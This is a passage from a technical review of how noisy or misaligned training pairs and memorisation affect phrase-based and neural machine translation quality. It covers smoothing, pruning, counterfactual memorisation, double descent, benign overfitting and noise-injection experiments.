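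Low uncertainty alone did not make translations worse. Moore and Quirk designed a model in which different divisions of a sentence did not compete. Its uncertainty was 1.38 bits, compared with 4.30 for ordinary counts, but the two translated about equally well with the loosest search settings. The earlier models did worse because they concentrated probability on phrases too rare to be useful.

Another solution was to stop each sentence pair from serving as evidence for itself. In *Training Phrase Translation Models with Leaving-One-Out*, Wuebker, Mauser and Ney (2010) subtracted the counts from sentence pair $n$ before using the phrase table to divide that pair into phrases:

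$$P_{-n}(t \mid s) = \frac{\text{count}(s,t) - \text{count}_n(s,t)}{\text{count}(s) - \text{count}_n(s)}$$

A phrase pair that occurs only in sentence pair $n$ now has a count of zero. Wuebker and colleagues gave such pairs a tiny probability, smaller for longer phrases, so that the decoder would use them only when nothing else fitted. On German-English development sentences, training without this correction scored 25.4 BLEU, slightly below the 25.7 from ordinary counting. The correction raised the score to 26.5 and shortened the average source phrase from 2.5 words to 1.6. Their training corpus, from the European Parliament, was fairly clean, so correct sentence pairs were enough to cause the overfitting.

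### Smoothing, pruning and the language model

Smoothing reduces the confidence of estimates that rest on little evidence. One family of methods that Foster and colleagues tested subtracts a fixed discount $D$ from every count and redistributes what it has removed. They applied it to $P(s \mid t)$, but it works the same way in the other direction:

$$P(t \mid s) = \frac{\text{count}(s,t) - D}{\text{count}(s)} + \alpha(s)\,P_b(t)$$

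$P_b(t)$ is a general distribution over target phrases that ignores the source phrase, and $\alpha(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The discount comes from the table, as $D = n_1/(n_1 + 2n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of phrase pairs that occur once and twice. If four times as many pairs occur once as occur twice, $D$ is two thirds. The first term then falls only from 0.80 to about 0.79 for translation A, but from 1 to 0.33 for a phrase that occurred once.

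Discounting treats correct and incorrect one-off phrase pairs alike. A second family of methods can tell some of them apart by looking at the words inside the phrases. If a misaligned sentence has paired *um acht Uhr* ("at eight o'clock") with *our office*, the phrase pair may be unique, but *acht* and *office* have both occurred many times elsewhere, almost never as translations of each other, so a score based on word translations will be low. Such a score pools evidence from many sentences, which rare phrases lack.

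In the experiments on European languages, every smoothing method beat plain relative frequencies by at least 0.45 BLEU. Combining discounting with word-level scores gained an average of 1.6 points across six translation directions. On a larger Chinese-English collection, the best method gained 1.1 points. Foster and colleagues did not add noise, so these gains reflect the harm from trusting rare phrases in general, not from wrong sentence pairs specifically.

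Pruning removes weakly supported entries altogether. Johnson and colleagues asked, for each phrase pair, how likely it was that the two phrases would occur together as often as they did by chance. If $N$ is the number of sentence pairs, and $C(s)$, $C(t)$ and $C(s,t)$ are the numbers that contain the source phrase, the target phrase and both, Fisher's exact test gives

$$p = \sum_{k \ge C(s,t)} \frac{\binom{C(s)}{k}\binom{N-C(s)}{C(t)-k}}{\binom{N}{C(t)}}$$

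If two phrases each occur once, in the same sentence pair, $p$ is exactly $1/N$. If the source phrase occurs once but the target phrase occurs in 50 sentences, $p$ is $50/N$, which is weaker evidence, even though $P(t \mid s)$ is 1 in both cases. If two phrases occur together twice and never apart, $p$ is about $2/N^2$, which is far stronger evidence.

The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English at increasing levels of pruning, without smoothing.

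| Entries kept | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.39 | 27.26 | 20.74 |
| 63–68%, including all pairs of one-off phrases | 26.32 | 28.00 | 21.27 |
| 14–17%, excluding all pairs of one-off phrases | 26.34 | 28.27 | 21.22 |
| 11–13% | 26.51 | 28.45 | 21.36 |

Removing nearly 90% of the phrase table improved the translations. Most of the gain came from the first step, which removed only pairs with weaker evidence than a pair whose two phrases each occurred once, in the same sentence pair. The next step deleted those one-off pairs, about half the original table, and changed the scores by less than 0.3. The entries that most resemble memorised examples therefore had little effect, probably because a phrase that occurred once in 700,000 sentence pairs seldom occurs in a test sentence, and the decoder can usually build its translation from shorter phrases. The parliamentary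 data contained few misaligned pairs, so one-off entries from a noisier corpus might do more damage.

Smoothing and pruning largely address the same weakness. Johnson and colleagues found that heavy pruning brought little or no further improvement on these corpora when combined with the best smoothing. Johnson later reported in *Conditional Significance Pruning* (2012) that pruning improved quality especially on very large corpora such as Giga-FrEn, the noisiest of the corpora that Goutte and colleagues checked. This is consistent with pruning removing errors, although the size of the corpus could also explain it.

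The language model provides a separate safeguard. Suppose the phrase table still lists *our office* as a translation of *um acht Uhr*. After *the train leaves*, the language model will give *at eight o'clock* a much higher probability, which can be enough to keep *our office* out of the translation. Shuffling sentence pairs does not weaken this safeguard, because the language model is trained only on the target side. However, the language model does not help with errors that read well, such as *at nine o'clock*.

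Lopez and Resnik (2006), in *Word-Based Alignment, Phrase-Based Translation*, built a phrase-based Chinese-English system by adding one score at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most. With only a phrase probability, the system reached 5.7 BLEU on the development sentences. Adding a language model raised this to 16.9, a word count to 23.7, and the full set of eight scores to 30.1. The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the scores were added, but the phrase table clearly does not produce good translations by itself.

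### Errors that repeat

The analysis by Goutte and colleagues depends on errors being spread evenly, which they called "a key assumption". They acknowledged that real errors sometimes follow a pattern, but argued that people would easily detect and correct frequent ones and that rare ones would not matter. They thought it implausible that errors could be frequent enough to mislead a system yet hard to notice, and they had seen none in their manual checks. Those checks covered about 300 pairs from each of four corpora, too few to reveal a wrong translation of one particular phrase. Another of their assumptions made the test harsher than reality, because a shuffled pair contains almost nothing correct, whereas many real misaligned pairs partly match.

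Faulty word alignment is one possible source of repeated errors. Lopez and Resnik split a corpus of about a million correct sentence pairs into 1,000 pieces and aligned each piece separately, which left the alignment program with much less evidence. The alignment error rate rose from 23% to 39%, and the BLEU score on the test set fell from 28.0 to 25.9. That drop is bigger than the Hansard system's when 70% of its sentence pairs were misaligned. The two systems are not directly comparable, but the drop might be larger because an alignment program with little data repeats similar mistakes. The damaged system still had good translations among its candidates, and choosing the best of the top 1,000 for each test sentence would have given a score of 37.4.

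Machine-translated web pages are a clearer case, because a program that mistranslates a phrase is likely to do so every time. The wrong translation then accumulates counts, as C does in the worked example. In *MT Detection in Web-Scraped Parallel Corpora*, Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis (2011) estimated that machines had translated about half of all web content in Latvian and Lithuanian. More recently, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that machine-generated text dominates the translations available online in less widely used languages.

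Rarrick and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise poor translations and tested its effect on a statistical system that translates fragments of sentence structure. For English-Latvian, trusted data alone gave 21.5 BLEU on a test set of mixed text. Adding all the web data raised this to 29.7, and adding only the million sentence pairs that the classifier rated highest, fewer than half the total, raised it to 30.1. On a second Latvian test set, of news, the same selection did worse than the full data, scoring 14.4 against 15.2. The full data also did best for Romanian, Japanese and German. Repeated errors seem to have hurt the statistical system only where they were very common, and even there the extra data mostly made up for them. Simard (2014), in *Clean data for training statistical MT*, added machine translations to training data under controlled conditions and likewise found that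 they could be harmful in some situations.

Copy noise is a more extreme test, because every copied pair supports the same wrong answer. At the highest level in the 2018 experiment, each German phrase was paired with itself about as often as with all its English translations combined. On counts alone, the copy should beat the usual translation by about 50 to 40, as in the worked example. Yet the phrase-based system lost only 2.9 BLEU and almost never copied a whole sentence, which dilution can't explain. The language model offered less protection than usual, since half its training text was now German. Tuning may have helped, because it uses correctly translated sentences to set the weight of each score and can reduce the influence of any score that favours copying. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not isolate the effect of tuning.

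## Memorisation and why gradient training produces it

The third premise is that gradient training makes neural networks memorise outliers, meaning that a network predicts an atypical example, whether wrong or merely rare, because that example was in its training data. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign one label to each picture, so the results carry over only partly to translation.

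### Counterfactual memorisation

A network that predicts a training example well has not necessarily memorised it, since it might have predicted the example equally well without training on it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, therefore defined memorisation by comparing models that had trained on an example with models that had not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to text:

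$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S'), x)\right]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the training data, where $S$ contains example $x$ and $S'$ does not. $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ measures how well a model predicts $x$. If models predict 80% of a document's tokens correctly after training on it and 30% otherwise, the document's score is 0.5.

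Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. Comparing the two groups gave a score for every document without the millions of runs needed to retrain with each one left out in turn. Unconventional text scored highest. An announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, while a news report about a school suspension scored 0.28. *Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) applied the same comparison to translation models.

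Counterfactual memorisation differs from verbatim recall, which is reproducing a training text word for word. Much of the text that researchers had extracted from language models occurred many times in the training data, and such text tends to score low on counterfactual memorisation. Two notices about newly listed stock options, which differed mainly in the company and the prices, each scored only 0.036, because a model that had not trained on one of them could predict it from the many similar notices. The news report's score of 0.28 means that, when given the correct preceding words, models trained on it predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not, which they could do without being able to recite it.

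Zero training error is also distinct from memorisation. Networks fit MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, almost perfectly, but Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that they memorised little of it. Most digits look so much like others that a network can classify them without having trained on those particular images. The language models of Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, by contrast, did memorise documents, although after 60 passes over the data they predicted only 44% to 66% of their training tokens correctly.

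Overfitting usually means that further training worsens predictions on new data. In those language models it began around the fifth pass, when training error was still far from zero. The copy noise in the 2018 translation experiment may have caused overfitting without counterfactual memorisation, since removing any one copied pair would presumably have changed little when so many others followed the same rule.

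Feldman showed that the average memorisation score across a dataset equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A large gap therefore means a lot of memorisation, but test accuracy can still be high.

### From the gradient to a memorised example

The last step of a neural translation model produces a score, or logit, $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

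$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the training target is token $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq y$$

To reduce the loss, gradient descent raises the target's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the target, and lowers the other logits by the same total. The gradient on the target's logit therefore has a magnitude of 0.999 when the network predicts the target at 0.001, about ten times the 0.1 for a target predicted at 0.9.

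This imbalance grows during training. At the start, every token has a tiny probability, so every example pulls about equally hard. Correct examples share regularities and tend to pull in compatible directions, while random errors pull in unrelated ones. Once the correct targets have reached a probability of 0.99, each pulls with a strength of 0.01, and a wrong target still near zero pulls about 100 times as hard. In a corpus with 2% errors, the errors would then account for about two thirds of the total pull.

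A strong pull does not by itself cause memorisation. Suppose that 100 training examples look identical to the network, and that 98 have the right target while two have the same wrong one. If $n_k$ is the number of examples with target $k$, the derivatives for that token's logit add up to

$$100\,p_k - n_k$$

This gradient is zero when $p_k = n_k/100$, so the probabilities settle at 0.98 and 0.02. Each of the 98 right targets then contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.02, and each of the two wrong ones contributes 0.98, so both groups total 1.96 and cancel. These probabilities are the relative frequencies that a phrase table would contain. When a network cannot subdivide a context, it dilutes errors just as a count table does.

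However, if something in the input distinguishes the two wrong examples, such as a name that occurs in none of the other 98, the network can learn different logits for sentences with that name and fit both groups. This reduces the average loss from about 0.098 to nearly zero, and gradient descent tends towards this solution if the network has enough capacity and training time. A network can therefore memorise an error only if it can distinguish that example from similar ones with the right target.

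A neural translation model predicts each target token from the whole source sentence and the target tokens before it, a combination that nearly always occurs only once in the corpus. The next token then has a relative frequency of 1, so maximum likelihood favours giving it all the probability, whether it is right or wrong. In a phrase table, this happens only for phrases that occur once.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) makes a similar point about classifiers. If every training input is different, each has exactly one label, so the sample contains no visible noise. For example, if *Der Zug fährt um acht Uhr ab* occurs once in translation data, paired with *Our office is closed on Sundays*, no second translation contradicts the first.

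### How one example affects other inputs

Other sentences can still contradict the error, because all of them share the network's parameters. The effect is easiest to calculate for a network whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x)$. One training step on example $x$, with step size $\eta$, changes the logits for another input $x'$ by

$$\Delta z_k(x') = \eta\,\left(\mathbf{1}[k = y] - p_k(x)\right)\,\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$$

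The term $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The dot product measures how much the two inputs have in common. If it is zero, learning the error does not affect the model's output for $x'$. If it is large, *Our* also becomes a more likely first word for other sentences about trains. Training on the correct translations of those sentences then lowers that probability again, and what remains of the error depends mostly on features that the other sentences lack.

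In a deep network, the features change during training too. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) compared the internal activations that clean and wrongly labelled examples produced in small networks. In the two deeper networks, the two sets of activations became less alike as training went on, especially in the later layers. One would expect this if training builds features that separate wrongly labelled examples from the clean ones they resemble.

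Feldman and Zhang found other evidence that memorisation happens mainly in the features. They trained 4,000 complete networks on random subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 18,099 images had memorisation scores above 0.25. When they took the features from one network trained on all the images and retrained just the last layer on the subsets, only 38 images scored that high. The features had apparently already placed the unusual images near others with the same label.

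### Random labels and the order of learning

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) drew attention to memorisation with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, after replacing the true labels with random ones. One network with about 1.6 million parameters learned every random label. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing, compared with 85.75% when it was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels.

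Random labels took only slightly longer to learn than true ones. The networks also fitted partly corrupted labels perfectly at every noise level, but their test error rose steadily with the amount of noise. They started to fit random pixels sooner than real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggested that random images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which would make arbitrary labels easier to assign. This is consistent with the condition that a network must be able to tell examples apart.

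The experiment proved that networks can memorise, but a network with nothing else to learn may behave differently from one trained on mostly correct data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues examined this difference in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) by training 100 randomly initialised networks for one pass each over the data. With real data, the networks consistently got some examples right and others wrong. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty, as one would expect if the networks had few shared patterns to learn.

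They then corrupted between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels. The networks thus learned simple patterns before exceptions. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Many later methods for training on noisy labels rely on this order of learning, including *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

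The order in which a network learns patterns depends on how simple they are, not on whether they are correct. A network might learn a rule such as copying the source as early as it learns to translate. Stopping training early should therefore limit the memorisation of random errors but might do little about systematic ones. Early stopping may be one reason shuffled pairs harmed Khayrallah and Koehn's network so little.

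### Double descent

Fitting more of the noise does not always make a network worse. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained networks of increasing size on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose, then fell again. It peaked when a network was just large enough to fit the whole training set, including the wrong labels. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* adds that changing the amount of label noise moved the peak.

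A possible explanation is that a network at this threshold has few ways to fit all the labels, so fitting the wrong ones distorts its other predictions. A larger network can fit all the labels in many ways, and training may find one that causes less distortion. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) offers some support, reporting that beyond the threshold, a measure of the network's effective complexity kept rising on training images but fell on test images.

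The same rise and fall can occur during training, and more data can make a network worse if it moves the threshold closer to the network's size. Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent in translation models, as co-author Boaz Barak (2019) reported in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally does not appear when researchers compare language models of different sizes, perhaps because stopping training early removes it.

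*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that double descent also occurs in linear models and in random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Double descent therefore cannot explain why noise harms neural translation more than phrase-based translation, but it does show that memorising the same errors can harm one network much more than another.

### The long-tail argument

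Feldman argued that a learner may have to fit errors in order to be accurate. The argument depends on the following premises:

1. Data consist of many subpopulations, such as photographs of a particular bird from a particular angle. Most are rare, but together the rare ones make up a substantial share of the data.
2. For many subpopulations, a learner cannot predict the label until it has seen at least one example.
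3. A learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is. In a training set of $n$ examples, many subpopulations will occur exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around $1/n$ and could well occur again in new data, while others are so rare that they almost certainly will not.
4. One example is not enough to tell these two kinds of subpopulation apart.

A learner that ignores examples that appear only once will therefore make avoidable errors on the subpopulations that recur. To approach the best possible accuracy, it has to fit useless outliers along with useful rare examples.

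Feldman quantified the cost in a simplified model with correct labels, where each subpopulation is a single item:

$$\text{error} \geq \text{optimal error} + \tau_1 \cdot (\text{expected number of one-off examples not fitted})$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of an item that has occurred once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

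Here $\alpha$ is an item's frequency, and the averages are over the items that might occur. Feldman considered a case with 50,000 items, 50,000 training examples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then one-offs, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, a learner that only guesses the labels of one-off examples gets nine in ten wrong. Its extra error is $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or about 7 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable 15%. If no items had frequencies near $1/n$, ignoring the one-offs would add almost no error.

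The argument extends to data with wrong labels if the label on a one-off example is still more likely to be correct than any other label, given everything else the learner has seen. Fitting that label is then the best strategy, even though some of these labels will be wrong. If an example belongs to a well-represented subpopulation, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and Feldman notes that memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

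In translation, the condition holds for only some outliers. The meaning of *Da liegt der Hund begraben* does not follow from its words, so a system that has seen the idiom once has little evidence beyond the translation it was given. The words in the sentence about the train, however, have familiar translations elsewhere in the corpus, which make *Our office is closed on Sundays* very unlikely to be right. An ideal learner would fit the idiom and ignore the misaligned pair. Feldman's argument therefore gives a stronger reason to memorise rare translations than to memorise gross misalignments. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also warns that memorising errors may lower accuracy when the noise rate is high.

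Arpit and colleagues took the dropout result as a sign that memorisation is not needed for learning. Feldman disputed this, arguing that nearly all of their networks must have memorised many labels, because they still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly while reaching at most 78% accuracy on test images. Two of the methods did keep networks from fitting the training set completely, but with those methods, networks that were less able to fit random labels also had lower test accuracy.

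### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the long-tail theory by estimating memorisation scores and then retraining networks without the memorised images. They estimated the scores from networks trained on random 70% subsets of the data, using 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points.

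The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, although they included both mislabelled images and unusual but correctly labelled ones. The experiment did not separate the two, so the correctly labelled images may have helped by more than 3.4 points while the mislabelled ones did some harm.

The theory also predicts that a memorised example should help with the few test examples that resemble it. To check this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image in which training on the first made a network at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify the second correctly. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet, but only 35 in MNIST. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on just one training image.

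The table shows what happened in CIFAR-100 when the researchers removed the training images in these pairs, averaged over 100 runs.

| Test images | All training images | Influential images removed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 influenced images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

A large drop on the 888 images was expected because Feldman and Zhang chose them for their dependence on the removed images. But these 888 images also account for nearly all of the overall drop, 2.38 of 2.54 points, so the memorised examples helped with their close counterparts and hardly affected anything else. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates, an artefact of how people collected the photographs, but more than 80% of the influences were weaker and mostly linked similar images from different sets.

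If wrong examples work the same way, a memorised error should mislead a network only on a few similar inputs. This damage would be much more limited than what copy noise caused. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, were the first to test the long-tail theory empirically on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts their results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can help more widely, by letting a model combine rare features it has only seen separately.

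### When fitting noise is harmless

A model interpolates its training data when it fits every label, right or wrong. Theorists call this benign overfitting if the model's error on new data still approaches the lowest achievable level as the training set grows. They call it tempered if the error settles above that level, and catastrophic if the model fails completely. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses "benign interpolation" instead, because "overfitting" implies poor predictions on new data.

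Nikolaou separates what a model stores from what it expresses. Storage is the information about the training labels that one could recover from the model. Every interpolating model stores all of the label noise, so storage cannot explain why some predict well and others badly. Expression is the extent to which a prediction depends on the particular sample that the model trained on:

$$V(x) = H(h_W(x))$$

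Here $h_W(x)$ is the trained model's prediction for a new input $x$, and $H$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of that prediction when the model is trained repeatedly on fresh samples. If every sample leads to the same prediction, $V(x)$ is zero.

Nikolaou compared five interpolating learners on an artificial two-class task with 4,096 training examples. Each label had a 10% or 20% chance of being wrong, depending on the input. All five learners stored about 2,437 bits of label noise. The last column gives each learner's error above the unavoidable 15%, in percentage points.

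| Learner | How it predicts for new inputs | Expressed information (bits) | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | Majority label among examples with the same relevant feature | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | Combined vote of many decision trees | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | Sum of many trees, each correcting the earlier ones | 0.406 | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | Label of the most similar training example | 0.642 | 12.5 |
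| Single decision tree | Label at the end of one branch | 0.660 | 13.1 |

Nikolaou built the memorise-and-smooth learner to show that a learner can store label errors without applying them to new inputs. It keeps all its training labels, errors included, but uses them only when an input is identical to a training example. The nearest-neighbour learner stores the same errors but passes them on to new inputs, much as the translation memory of Goutte and colleagues did. The comparison included no neural network, so it does not show how one would rank against these learners.

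*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which fitting noise always does harm. It considers smooth functions that pass through every training point, with a fixed number of input dimensions. Such a function has to bend to reach a wrong label, and because it is smooth, it cannot bend back at once, so each wrong label spoils the predictions in a small region around it. More data make these regions smaller but also more numerous, so their total size does not shrink to zero. The prediction error stays at least a fixed amount above the best possible level, however large the training set. The theorem covers functions that are nearly as smooth as the data allow, within a certain range of smoothness.

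Fitting noise can be harmless when inputs have very many dimensions, because an error can then lie further from its neighbours. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kornowski and others that overfitting in two-layer networks was benign when the number of dimensions exceeded roughly the square of the number of examples, but only tempered in one dimension. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, found that adding an intercept to a linear classifier can raise the number of dimensions required for benign overfitting, and that the extra constraints are strongest when some labels are wrong.

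*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives when overfitting harms a transformer trained on partly wrong labels. With $N$ training examples and an input signal-to-noise ratio of $\text{SNR}$, overfitting is benign if $N \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ is large enough and harmful if it is too small, so more data can compensate for a weak signal.

Translation models do not exactly match any of these cases. A whole sentence has many features that could distinguish it from others, but training corpora often contain many millions of target tokens, while the models' internal vectors typically have only hundreds or a few thousand dimensions. This is far from the regime in which Kornowski and others found overfitting to be benign. Translation models also stop well short of fitting every token, so theorems about interpolation do not strictly apply to them. Experiments are therefore needed to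 determine how much of the noise a translation model stores and how much of it reaches new translations.

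## Which noisy examples sequence models memorise, and what harm follows

Translation models memorise part of their training data, but mostly pairs that are rare or slightly wrong. They tend not to learn grossly misaligned pairs, even after very long training. When researchers deliberately made a model memorise wrong pairs, its overall translation quality barely changed. The harm they found was mostly confined to the memorised sentences and similar text.

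### A map of five million sentence pairs

Dankers and colleagues took one million English sentences that had translations into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian, which made five million pairs. For each language they trained 40 Transformers for 100 epochs, each on a random half of the pairs. A model's score for a pair was the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the target tokens:

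$$\text{score}(x, y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)\right)^{1/T}$$

A single surprising token can lower this score a lot. If nine of ten tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the tenth has 0.001, the score is 0.46.

A pair's coordinates on the map are its average score from models that trained on it and its average score from models that did not. The difference between these scores is the pair's counterfactual memorisation. It is small if the models predict the translation well without training on it, or if they never learn it.

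Rare words were a strong sign of memorisation. The rank correlation between memorisation and the frequency of the rarest target token was −0.46. Words that the tokeniser split into many pieces were also associated with higher memorisation, as were long sentences, though less strongly.

By contrast, pairs whose two sides had little in common kept low scores through all 100 epochs, even in models that had trained on them, although one might expect a model to need memorisation most for these pairs. Pairs with some overlap were typically memorised more than pairs with full overlap or none.

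Because the English sentences were the same in all five languages, the researchers could compare good and bad translations of the same sentence. Models easily learned the correct Spanish translation of "She's not a child anymore", but failed to learn the German one, which meant "You spoiled the child, Matthew". They could learn subtler errors, such as a French version of "Kenneth, what are you doing here?" that left out the name and a German version of "We need a viable suspect" that left out "viable". Models generally predicted targets like these well only if they had trained on them.

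A likely reason is that a small error requires the model to store only one or two changes to a translation it can already produce, whereas almost every word of a misaligned target is unexpected. A hand check of 250 English-Dutch pairs fits this explanation. Targets that left out part of the source were easier to memorise than targets that added something, and only additions require the model to produce words it can't predict from the source.

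These results come from fairly clean data. Dankers and colleagues had removed pairs with very different lengths and pairs in which 30% or more of the source words reappeared in the target, so the map provides almost no evidence about copy noise. In an appendix, they repeat the analysis on a million English-Dutch pairs drawn at random from a noisier collection. Many more of these pairs had memorisation scores close to 1, although the researchers did not determine how many were errors and how many were merely unusual. Larger or longer-trained systems would probably memorise more too.

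In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained models on bigger corpora of 12 to 48 million pairs and automatically rated the quality of each pair. Here too, the lower the rating, the less often a model's own translation matched the target in the corpus.

Errors made by people may be easier to memorise than the artificial errors that researchers usually test. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared the two in named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and labelling them by type, such as person, location or organisation. A human annotator might label "Swiss" as a location, which is wrong but plausible, while a program that inserts errors might label "Grand Prix" as one. Models memorised the real errors immediately and the simulated ones only later. Real errors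 also lowered F1, a score that combines how many names a model finds with how many of its answers are right, by an average of 2.5 points more than simulated errors did.

### What happens without the memorised pairs

Dankers and colleagues tested on English-Dutch whether memorising does general damage to a translation model. They chose 55 points on the map, removed the pairs nearest to one point at a time, and trained three new models each time. Removing highly memorised pairs generally did the most harm, which suggests that memorising them does not do general damage. Removing pairs with similar scores in both groups of models did the least harm. The highly memorised pairs contained more varied word sequences, which may be why they were more useful. These results agree with the image experiments of Feldman and Zhang.

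Dankers and colleagues also tested for hallucinations by inserting an extra token into source sentences, counting a hallucination when the BLEU score fell below 1. Models that had trained on the sentences hallucinated more often on those with high memorisation scores. A second set of models, trained on other data, did not show this association, so it seems to come from training on the sentences and not simply from their being hard to translate.

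### Fragility around memorised examples

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) had earlier found a much sharper contrast in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained ten Transformers on random subsets of about 101,000 pairs, drawn from a small German-English corpus of translated talks with 160,000 pairs. They estimated counterfactual memorisation from how closely the models' translations matched the reference, then compared the 100 most memorised examples with 100 random ones.

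For each example, they put one of 30 common words at the start of the German sentence and translated it again. They counted a hallucination if the first translation was at least roughly right and the new one had almost nothing in common with it. The result depended heavily on how they measured the match when estimating memorisation.

| Measure used to estimate memorisation | Memorised examples that produced a hallucination | Random examples that produced a hallucination |
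|---|---|---|
| Overlap in short character sequences | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Exact match of the whole sentence | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

The difference between 8 and 4 is too small to mean much. Exact matching misses cases where a model reproduces a long sentence with one word changed, so it may pick out the wrong examples as most memorised. The first two results are still large enough to make the link between memorisation and fragility convincing, at least for small models trained on little data.

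Most of the memorised examples that Raunak and colleagues printed were odd but correct. One paired *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam* with "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Their examples of low memorisation included a misaligned pair, which matched a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" with "it looks like the technological problem is solved" and had a memorisation value of 0.08. So the fragility experiment shows what happens near unusual examples in general but provides little evidence about errors.

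### Four patterns of wrong pairs

Raunak and colleagues also added errors deliberately. They combined the 160,000 pairs with 21,000 wrong ones, about 12% of the total, in one of four patterns:

- **Random pairs:** 21,000 different German sentences, each with a different unrelated English sentence.
- **Repeated pairs:** 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times.
- **One source, many targets:** 21 German sentences, each paired with 1,000 different unrelated English sentences.
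- **Many sources, one target:** 21 English sentences, each paired with 1,000 different unrelated German sentences.

Most of the added text came from a separate, larger corpus. The researchers tested each model on ordinary test sentences from the talks and on 21 German sentences chosen to resemble the noise. Those 21 sentences were in the training data for the second and third patterns but not for the other two.

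| Noise added | BLEU on the ordinary test set | BLEU on the 21 sentences, against correct translations | Output for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 20.59 | No hallucinations |
| Random pairs | 33.75 | 12.90 | 7 hallucinations |
| Repeated pairs | 33.89 | 0.39 | The wrong targets, reproduced perfectly |
| One source, many targets | 34.03 | 0.55 | 16 with phrases repeated over and over |
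| Many sources, one target | 33.26 | 12.82 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact training targets |

The repeated pairs are the purest case of memorised errors. The model learned all 21 perfectly, but its score on the ordinary test set did not fall. That result alone does not refute the usual explanation, which concerns thousands of different errors, as in the random pairs. But the random pairs did not lower the test score either.

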